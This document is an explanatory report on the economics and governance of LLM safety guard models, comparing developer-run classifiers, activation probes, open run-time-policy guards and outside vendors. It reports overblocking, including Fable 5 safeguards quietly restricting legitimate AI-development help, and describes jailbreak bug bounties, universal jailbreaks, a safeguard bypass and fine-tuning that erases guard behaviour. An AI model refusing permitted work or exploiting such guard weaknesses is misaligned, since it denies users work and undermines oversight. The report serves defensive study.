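| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | $0.03 | $0.0042 | 7 times |
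| ThinkGuard | $0.17 | $0.0413 | 4 times |

ThinkGuard's figure probably understates the saving from batching, since the researchers let the model generate more text in the batched run. With batching, the guard handles more messages per second, but each customer waits at least as long for a verdict because a message has to wait for its whole batch.

Small deployers gain the least because they rarely have enough messages to fill a batch. If the pharmacy receives 5,000 questions a day and checks each question and its answer, it runs 10,000 checks. The larger Qwen3Guard would keep an H100 busy for about half an hour a day at that volume. Renting the H100 around the clock would cost about $1,720 a month.

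The pharmacy could buy the same checks from an inference company for far less. If each check uses 500 tokens, a month of checks comes to 150 million tokens, or $30 at Together AI's price for Llama Guard 4. Even with the cheaper A100, at $1,080 a month, the pharmacy would need more than about 360,000 checks a day before self-hosting became cheaper. The chip could handle that many, since the larger Qwen3Guard took about 10 milliseconds per prompt in batches, but the pharmacy doesn't have enough customers to need them.

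Inference companies can charge low prices because they batch many customers' requests together. This gives hosting an economy of scale that guard development lacks. A university group can train and publish a guard on a modest budget, but a small deployer will usually pay less to use that guard through an inference company than to run it alone. Hosting may therefore be more concentrated than development, but the published tests don't include the traffic figures needed to check this.

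A deployer that already rents chips for its main model can save money by running a small guard on the same machine, where the extra cost may be close to nothing. But a failure of that machine would take down both models, so the guard would not be operationally independent.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

People who host their own guard model usually download it from Hugging Face. Waibl and colleagues identify nearly all the open guards in their test by their Hugging Face page names. In early September 2026, NVIDIA, which develops one of those guards, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*, roughly $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join NVIDIA.

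Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets when the deal was announced, according to NVIDIA's own figures, reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department routinely questions companies about proposed mergers, and its inquiries may lead to no action.

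Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026) expects the deal to attract attention from competition regulators in Paris and Brussels too. Hugging Face has French founders, and half its employees work in Paris. However, Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, lists past investigations of NVIDIA in the US, the UK, the EU, France, South Korea and China, and judges that they have largely stalled.

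The purchase would give NVIDIA the site where rival developers publish their guard models, as well as some of the hosting. Fortune (2026) points out that Hugging Face sells hosting on NVIDIA chips, so the deal would bring NVIDIA back into cloud computing, a business it had reportedly scaled back about a year earlier.

As the site's owner, NVIDIA could change the download terms, rank its own guard higher in search results or track which rival guards were gaining users. It could not control copies that deployers had already downloaded, and developers who disliked the new terms could publish their weights elsewhere.

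NVIDIA also has little reason to make rival guards hard to find, because it releases its own for free and every popular open guard helps it sell chips. It would gain more from making Hugging Face work best with its own hardware. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to models, clouds and chips from across the industry, and that users will not need NVIDIA's chips. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* expects that promise to become the central issue in the competition reviews. Regulators could make it a binding condition of the sale.

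The purchase could also affect how people compare guards. Waibl and colleagues keep their leaderboard and four test datasets on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's guard ranks 15th of 24 systems on their input test, where it caught 87.6% of the harmful requests. After the purchase, NVIDIA would own the site that publishes this unflattering result. There is no sign that it would interfere, and Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that NVIDIA has promised more support for safety and evaluation. The researchers could move the leaderboard to another site fairly easily. Moving the datasets would take more care, because they contain harmful answers and the researchers restrict who may download them.

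## The view that the model's developer should run the guard

Anthropic runs its own classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI puts its own guards around its GPT-5.6 models. Both companies argue for this arrangement by explaining how their own systems work, and they spend little time criticising other people's guards. Their argument rests largely on things a separate supplier would struggle to do.

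The main argument for this view is that the developer has access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while writing an answer, which the user never sees. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its activations, and that a guard reading activations catches things that a guard reading text misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar classifiers that "watch the model and can intervene to stop unsafe answers during generation".

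The developer also has more traffic to learn from than a deployer such as the pharmacy, which has only the messages sent to its own chatbot. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, because a single message may reveal nothing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk.

A developer can change the model and the guard together. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more, which raised the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5%. OpenAI also improved how the guards handle context from several conversations.

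Finally, the developer is held responsible when safeguards fail. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

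### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the original method, which has five steps.

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
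2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary these examples. The researchers add harmless text from contractors, and use no customer messages for this.
4. The researchers fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.
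5. When a customer uses the product, the input classifier checks the whole prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

The permitted list gives the classifier harmless examples close to the forbidden subject, so that it learns where the boundary is and does not flag every mention of a chemical. The pharmacy's question about ibuprofen belongs on the permitted side.

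Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this version also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

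The second version was practical to sell. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 in every 10,000 requests. However, the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the first version. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

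### What the activations add

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the question. It caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing than the old pair. They then added a first classifier that needed less computing, and ran the exchange classifier only on the exchanges that the first one found suspicious. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses the main model's activations.

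A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The main model has already calculated a, so the probe only has to multiply and add. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

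The probe has to judge an answer as it unfolds, but its training labels covered whole exchanges. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. In training, they also gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so a harmless opening could keep its low score even if the answer later turned harmful.

In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

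| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, text only | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

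The saving in computing is very large, with Anthropic putting the total overhead at about 1% for one of its big models, down from 23.7%. The other gains are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, which compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 paper. In the researchers' table, the original design refused 0.073% of requests, so refusals fell by about a third. The text-only version refused fewer requests than the version with the probe.

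The last system's failure rate is based on one failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the text-only version's rate, testers would have found 1.7 failures on average, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement.

An experiment on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier human testing provides better evidence that activations carry extra information. The probe combined with a text classifier missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. But Anthropic made all three and trained them on the same kind of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether another company's text classifier would have helped as much as the probe did.

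Google reached similar conclusions about cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The best probes in the paper performed about as well as generalist supervisors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

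The Google researchers are more cautious than Anthropic about determined attackers. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a problem they largely fixed with new designs. They also say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes a position between the two. It calls activation monitors harder to bypass than text filters "in many cases", and recommends independent input and output filters alongside them.

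### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

Like gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's main internal guard, Safety Reasoner, applies a written policy to each text. It reasons before it gives a verdict, and OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed list of categories. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos at several points while OpenAI's models generate them.

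In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for this reasoning. If the other 84% went to serving users, the guard added about 19% to the computing needed to serve them, not far below the overhead of Anthropic's first commercial classifiers.

OpenAI accepts the cost partly because it can change policies quickly. It often launches a model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. A guard supplier could also rewrite a policy quickly, but it would have to wait for the developer or deployer to tell it what was going wrong.

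With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three models. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that reviewed the system card, the system pauses an answer when the activations look suspicious, and a separate check determines whether it resumes. Pausing and resuming answers is easiest for a company that runs both the model and the guard.

Safety Reasoner doesn't seem to depend on such access. Its open-weight relative, gpt-oss-safeguard, does about as well on two public tests in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the smaller open model has an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for Safety Reasoner. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the scores are 79.9% and 81.3%. Both sets test fairly ordinary moderation, so the gap may be wider in biology or cybersecurity.

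### Which parts need the developer

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI describe works on text, and another organisation could supply it.

| Part of the guard | What it needs | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and artificial training examples | A capable language model | Any guard developer |
| Exchange classifier or policy-reading guard | The questions and answers | A guard vendor or the deployer |
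| Monitoring across customers | Many customers' messages and account records | A large host, for the traffic it handles |
| Activation probe | The main model's activations | Only someone who runs the main model's weights |

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) shows that developers other than Anthropic can use the constitutional method. Its developers trained an open-weight guard from their own constitution, which lists the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism and support for victims. They finalised the constitution before generating any training data, much as Anthropic does.

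The argument from access is strong for closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.6, because only the developer, or a cloud company it trusts with the weights, can read the activations. This is a reason to let the developer run a probe, but not a reason for the developer to be the only one checking the text. In both Anthropic's and Google's systems, the best results came from combining a probe with a model that reads the text.

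A probe also works with only one model, because its weights match that model's activations. Anthropic therefore had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the pharmacy moved from Claude to DeepSeek, the probe would no longer work. The pharmacy would also lose Anthropic's text classifier, but only because Anthropic does not sell it separately.

The pharmacy would need its own guard even if it stayed with Claude. Anthropic trained the classifiers in these papers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not catch a dangerous mistake about blood-pressure tablets.

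Selling the text classifier separately would also let outsiders such as Waibl and colleagues compare it with other guards. Even Anthropic's published costs are incomplete. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gave illustrative figures because the real ones would have revealed commercial secrets about the model's design.

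### The developer's conflict of interest

Whoever sets a guard's threshold trades missed harm against false alarms. False alarms hurt the main model's developer more, because they annoy paying customers, who may go elsewhere, while the harm from a missed request usually falls on someone else. One would therefore expect developers to set lenient thresholds.

Their recent launches have gone the other way. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags harmless coding work even more often. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes starting with a very broad classifier and narrowing it over time. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially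 harmful activity as earlier ones. It also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

Strict classifiers can make commercial sense. The export controls cost Anthropic almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales, probably far more than it would have lost to some extra false alarms. Developers have also reduced the business they lose to false alarms. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, one of the company's Opus models can usually answer instead. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry on a less capable model.

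These pressures are strongest for the dangers that governments watch most closely, such as cyberattacks and weapons. No government is likely to suspend a model over one chatbot's bad advice about medicines. For everyday harms like that, these pressures do much less to offset the usual commercial incentive to be lenient.

A developer may also have reasons to block too much. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards restricted help with developing frontier language models, and that Anthropic had not made the restriction visible to users. The company defended the policy as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, but apologised for getting the balance wrong and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Some of the people affected presumably worked for Anthropic's competitors. A guard vendor without a model of its own would not be competing with them, so it would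 not have that reason to block their requests.

Developers can vary the guard by customer too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a programme giving approved security professionals access to models that refuse fewer cyber requests. This makes sense because defenders need to study vulnerabilities and OpenAI can check who they are. It also means one company writes the rules and decides who is exempt from them.

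### The developers' replies

Anthropic and OpenAI answer these worries by publishing test results, inviting outside testers and paying people to find faults.

OpenAI is fairly candid in its system card for GPT-5.6, but a deployer has to read it carefully. The tests of disallowed content run on the model without its system-level safeguards, and the jailbreak tests run without the full set. This is a sensible way to check the model's own training, but the deployer can't use those scores to judge the guard. The deployer also can't tell from the tenfold increase in blocking how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

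Outside testers have had access to Anthropic's guards. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. In a post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the model's safeguards before and after the June update and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

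Bug bounties bring in many more people, and Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, for both papers. The bounty for the first classifiers exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. A developer that runs the whole system can fix a fault like that itself, but a separate guard vendor might never learn of it.

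A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that other testers find. Nobody in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage, text-only version of its system that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. OpenAI runs its own automated search for such failures, which used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time for GPT-5.6.

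All of this testing is meant to find harmful requests that the guard misses. False alarms are harder for outsiders to study, because their rate depends on what ordinary customers ask. Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate on a month of its own traffic, in a trial that ran the new system in the background. Nobody outside the company can repeat that measurement without access to its customers' messages.

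## The view that open weights make the developer matter less

Outsiders cannot download Anthropic's classifiers, so they depend on tests that the company arranges or publishes. Supporters of open weights would rather use classifiers that anyone can download. They argue that the developer matters less if deployers can test a classifier, alter it and run it on their own machines.

### The case for open guards

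François and colleagues make this case in their report on the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who took part concluded that openness lets outsiders examine safety tools, lets people fix problems where they arise, and gives more cultures a say in what counts as harmful.

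One of their examples is average precision, which summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. Testers could not calculate it for closed services that withheld probability scores, as Azure's did, but they can read an open guard's scores directly from the model.

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, builds and promotes free safety software. In *Open Collaboration in Action*, Chang, Jernite and Shen make a joint case for ROOST and Hugging Face that no single model suits every organisation, so each one needs to bring its own policies and adapt the tools. In December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI brought 75 people together in San Francisco to try this with open guards. One team tested policies written in languages other than English for humanitarian aid work, which a large developer might not get round to doing.

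These advocates have some stake in the argument. It comes partly from the companies whose importance it plays down, though that doesn't make it wrong. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST as a $27 million non-profit formed by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. OpenAI also offered up to $50,000 in credits to selected participants at the San Francisco event. Employees of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Allen Institute, all of which have their own guards to promote, helped write the Columbia report.

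The argument is strongest on withdrawal, since every downloaded copy of Llama Guard 4 kept working when Together AI stopped offering the model. Deployers who use downloaded copies also don't have to adjust to a developer's updates. By contrast, OpenAI warns customers of its moderation service that they may need to recalibrate rules based on the service's scores as it upgrades the model.

### Who writes the rules

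Guards such as Llama Guard 4 learn their categories in training, so downloading one does not by itself let the deployer choose the rules. The deployer can choose them if the guard takes a written policy as input at run time, along with each text it checks.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, after working with ROOST to find out what developers needed and to test the model. OpenAI suggests using it for harms that are new or changing, for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and for deployers without enough examples to train one. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. The pharmacy fits the last case because it has few examples of dangerous advice.

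Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a smaller guard model, released in August 2026, that takes its policy in the form of a question. The two models differ mainly in their outputs.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion or 120 billion | 3 billion |
| What the deployer sends | One or more written policies, and the text | Instructions, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image |
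| What the guard returns | Written reasoning and a verdict | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Run-time policies can also make a guard less independent, even when it comes from another company. Suppose the pharmacy uses OpenAI's guard to check DeepSeek's model. The guard and the main model come from different companies, but the pharmacy wrote the rules and loses customers if they block too much. The guard can faithfully apply even a very lenient policy. Anyone judging the check's independence would have to read the policy, which the pharmacy has no obligation to show them.

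### One policy, two guards

Suppose the pharmacy writes this policy: "Flag any answer that tells a customer to stop, skip or change the dose of a prescribed medicine without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. Do not flag general information about side effects or interactions."

The customer from earlier asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. One possible answer is that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so the customer should check with the pharmacist first. A worse answer would be to skip the blood-pressure tablet on days when they take ibuprofen. Llama Guard 4 might put both answers under specialised medical advice, but the pharmacy's policy treats them differently.

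With gpt-oss-safeguard, the pharmacy's software sends the model both the policy and the draft answer. For the worse answer, the model should reason that the first sentence of the policy applies, because the draft tells the customer to skip a prescribed tablet and mentions no doctor or pharmacist. The model then gives its verdict, and the software withholds the answer.

The written reasoning helps most when the verdict is wrong. Many medicine leaflets tell patients who miss a dose to skip it if the next one is nearly due. A chatbot that repeats this harmless advice would break the pharmacy's policy as written. Someone at the pharmacy who spots the problem in the guard's reasoning can add an exception for leaflet instructions the same day.

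To apply the same policy with Shieldstral, the pharmacy would need to supply input in three parts. The first part is the instructions, which describe the setting, how strict to be and, optionally, what counts as unsafe. The pharmacy could put its exceptions there. The second part would be the question "Does this answer tell a customer to stop, skip or change the dose of a prescribed medicine without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist?" The third part is the draft answer.

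A language model chooses its next token by giving every possible token a number, called a logit. Shieldstral's score uses only the logits for "yes" and "no", written here as z:

score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

In a hypothetical example, the worse answer produces logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which gives a score of about 0.82. The better answer produces −1.0 and 2.0, which gives about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the software blocks the worse answer and releases the better one, but with a threshold of 0.9 it releases both.

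Mistral AI describes the scores as calibrated. If calibration were perfect, "yes" would be the right answer for about 82% of texts scoring 0.82. That may not hold for a question nobody has tried before, so the pharmacy should choose its threshold using some of its own answers, with a pharmacist deciding which ones are dangerous.

Mistral trained Shieldstral to tell similar policies apart. Its researchers wrote sets of easily confused rules, then had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. In the pharmacy's case, one rule might cover skipping a medicine and the other taking too much of it. A model trained only on a fixed list of policies could learn to recognise those policies without learning to interpret a new one.

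Shieldstral produces only one token per question and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's guard writes out its reasoning first, which takes longer. OpenAI sometimes saves time with its internal version by checking content while the user carries on. That suits a forum, where a moderator can delete a post later, but the pharmacy's customer might read the advice before the check finishes.

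A deployer could run Shieldstral on every answer and gpt-oss-safeguard only on those with middling scores. But Shieldstral takes one question at a time, so a pharmacy with ten rules would have to combine them into one long question or ask ten separate ones.

### What the developer still controls

A deployer that writes its own policy still depends on the developer's model to interpret it. The pharmacy's policy mentions "general information", and the guard's training affects where it draws the line between that and advice. One team at the San Francisco event looked for leanings from training by giving gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy, to see which ones it would classify as good.

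Inspection also has limits. A deployer can download Shieldstral's 3 billion parameters but can't read the model's rules in them as it could in a written policy, so it has to run tests. It also can't tell from the weights alone which examples the developer used or who labeled them. Mistral describes its sources only broadly, as a mix of real and synthetic data with many labeling schemes. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for one of its public tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, so an outsider without those policies could not repeat the test exactly.

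Most open guards still derive from a few large companies' base models. In *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), a report for Fortune, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun warns that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that made it. He argues that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's view of safety could crowd out others.

Thickstun's worry applies more to guards with fixed categories than to gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no required policy. But writing a good policy takes skill, and many deployers will probably copy an existing one. If thousands of them copy the same policy, its author will have much of the influence that Thickstun fears, regardless of who trained the model.

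Licences also affect what others can do with open weights. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral lets anyone, including companies of any size, use, change and redistribute them. Meta's licence sets a limit on company size and imposes naming rules on models built from Meta's. These differences may never affect a deployer that only runs a guard, but they will affect a startup that wants to sell an adapted version.

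An open licence also doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a "research preview", and Meta has gone a long time without releasing a successor to Llama Guard 4, which shows that a popular series can stall. A downloaded guard stays the same, but the messages it checks change. Run-time policies help somewhat, because the pharmacy can add a newly approved medicine to its policy, but it can't add support for a new language that way.

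### When adapting a guard breaks it

Supporters of open guards see the freedom to adapt them as an advantage, but retraining a guard can also damage it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and an older, 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

They fine-tuned each guard on 2,000 randomly chosen examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. These examples stood in for a company's harmless data. The training went through the data three times and adjusted a small set of added weights, a common method that takes little computing power. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for keywords that indicated a refusal.

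| Harmful prompts refused | Original guard | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Granite Guardian failed in all 20 of its replies. None was a refusal or a harmful answer, and the researchers describe such replies as off-topic and incoherent. In a real product, the result would depend on the surrounding software. Software that released every message the guard had not marked "unsafe" would let everything through, while software that required the word "safe" would block everything, and someone would notice within minutes.

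The other two results are harder to interpret. With 20 prompts, each one counts for five percentage points, so Llama Guard 3 went from one refusal to three. The unmodified guard may have correctly flagged more than one of the harmful prompts, because it is designed to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and a search for refusals could miss those verdicts. The researchers classed 90% of its original replies as ambiguous.

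A larger test on WildGuard gives better evidence of damage. Across four public sets of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3 classified each attack as successful or not, so its mistakes also affect these figures.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts lay, relative to the spread within each group. For Granite Guardian, this figure fell from 0.68 to exactly zero. They suggest that a specialised guard represents harm in a few directions among its activations, so a little training can erase that representation.

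Specialisation may be the cause, but I want to see the experiment repeated before blaming it. Several other measurements for Granite Guardian were also exactly zero, which is strange after such light training. A technical fault in the training run could produce the same pattern, and the researchers report no repeat runs.

The training data matters too, because Alpaca is used to train models to carry out instructions, while a guard has to classify them. It would make more sense for a pharmacy to adapt a guard by training it on pharmacy messages marked "safe" or "unsafe". The study is a good warning against careless retraining, but it doesn't show that careful retraining is dangerous.

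The proposed repair adds a penalty during fine-tuning. It works in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard and record its activations.
2. At several layers of the model, they find 32 directions in the activations that best capture the difference between the two groups.
3. During fine-tuning, they penalise the guard for moving its activations along those directions, with a heavier penalty for the directions it uses most.
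4. They adjust the strength of the penalty as training goes on.

The guard then learns by minimising

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. Every 20 steps, the researchers measure whether the new task and the penalty are pulling the model in similar directions. The result, s, runs from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for complete agreement. They multiply λ by (1 − s/2) to get a new target, so complete conflict raises the target by half and complete agreement halves it. They then move λ a twentieth of the way to the target to avoid sudden jumps.

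With the repair, WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. But successful attacks involving physical harm rose from zero to 10%. The researchers attribute this to having too few prompts of that kind among their 40 harmful ones. A deployer using this method would need prompts covering every harm it cares about, and would still have to test the guard afterwards.

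Open weights made both the study and the repair possible, because both require access to the guard's activations. Run-time policies also give deployers less reason to retrain.

### Whether publishing a guard helps attackers

Open weights let attackers study a guard as closely as its owners can. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that open models "can help attackers as well as defenders". Some experts in her report fear that gpt-oss-safeguard will give companies that use it a false sense of security. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so the risk may extend beyond the companies that adopt the guard.

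Others in the report think the release was worth the risk. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expects some short-term pain, followed by stronger defences as more people study the guard. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says determined attackers will probably succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He still sees value in open guards that stop less determined people.

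François and colleagues borrow a similar argument from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says that most security specialists favour publishing security tools because attackers often get hold of them anyway. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker who can't download a closed classifier has to test attacks on the live service, where the developer may notice and close the account.

How much this matters depends on what the guard protects. The pharmacy mostly needs to catch its own chatbot's mistakes, and a customer asking about ibuprofen has no reason to study the guard's weights. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, I think Krueger's objection is much stronger, because a single determined attacker could do enormous harm.

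### A guard that OpenAI kept closed

OpenAI, by contrast, didn't offer the weights for download when it announced its classifier for images of child sexual abuse on 16 November, though it published a model card that day (OpenAI, 2026). Approved organisations send images to OpenAI's service, and the classifier returns risk scores.

According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier is free, but organisations have to apply for it and get OpenAI's approval. They must also have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports that OpenAI will not provide the classifier to individual developers who have no training in reviewing this material.

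Those conditions could exclude a small company with no safety team. ROOST offers a free program called Coop that handles the reviewing and reporting, and OpenAI connected the classifier to it at launch. The company can run Coop on its own machines, but the classifier still runs on OpenAI's.

There are good reasons for the restrictions. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, and an offender with a private copy of the classifier could check which images would escape detection. The model also depended on data that few developers can get. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test the model on restricted data from past cases.

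The classifier seems to be a clear improvement on OpenAI's previous tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unidentified abuse images.

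The model card also shows that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed images of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of children in those groups. ROOST calls this the first model card for any classifier of its kind, so nobody can tell whether rival products do better.

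Open weights alone would not have revealed this gap, because finding it took labeled images that very few people may legally hold. OpenAI disclosed the gap without opening the model. Two of the people who praised the card in the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, Camille François and Juliet Shen, work with ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner. They also press OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. A deployer can lower its threshold to catch more of the missed images, which also produces more false alarms, but only OpenAI can retrain the classifier.

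## The view that guards should come from outside organisations

OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI all publish guards and also make the kind of model that a guard checks. Some critics think no company should do both. Such a company faces commercial pressure to be lenient, and it also has a reason to look hardest for the harms that could hurt the company itself. On this view, a deployer should get the guard from an organisation with no stake in the main model.

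### Who makes the argument

Security companies make the argument most bluntly. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026) claims that the guards that model developers and cloud platforms supply "are designed to protect the provider". Ray Canzanese, who directs the company's threat research, thinks developers mainly want to stop rivals from copying their models and to avoid liability for misuse. The developers' customers worry about other things, such as an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot.

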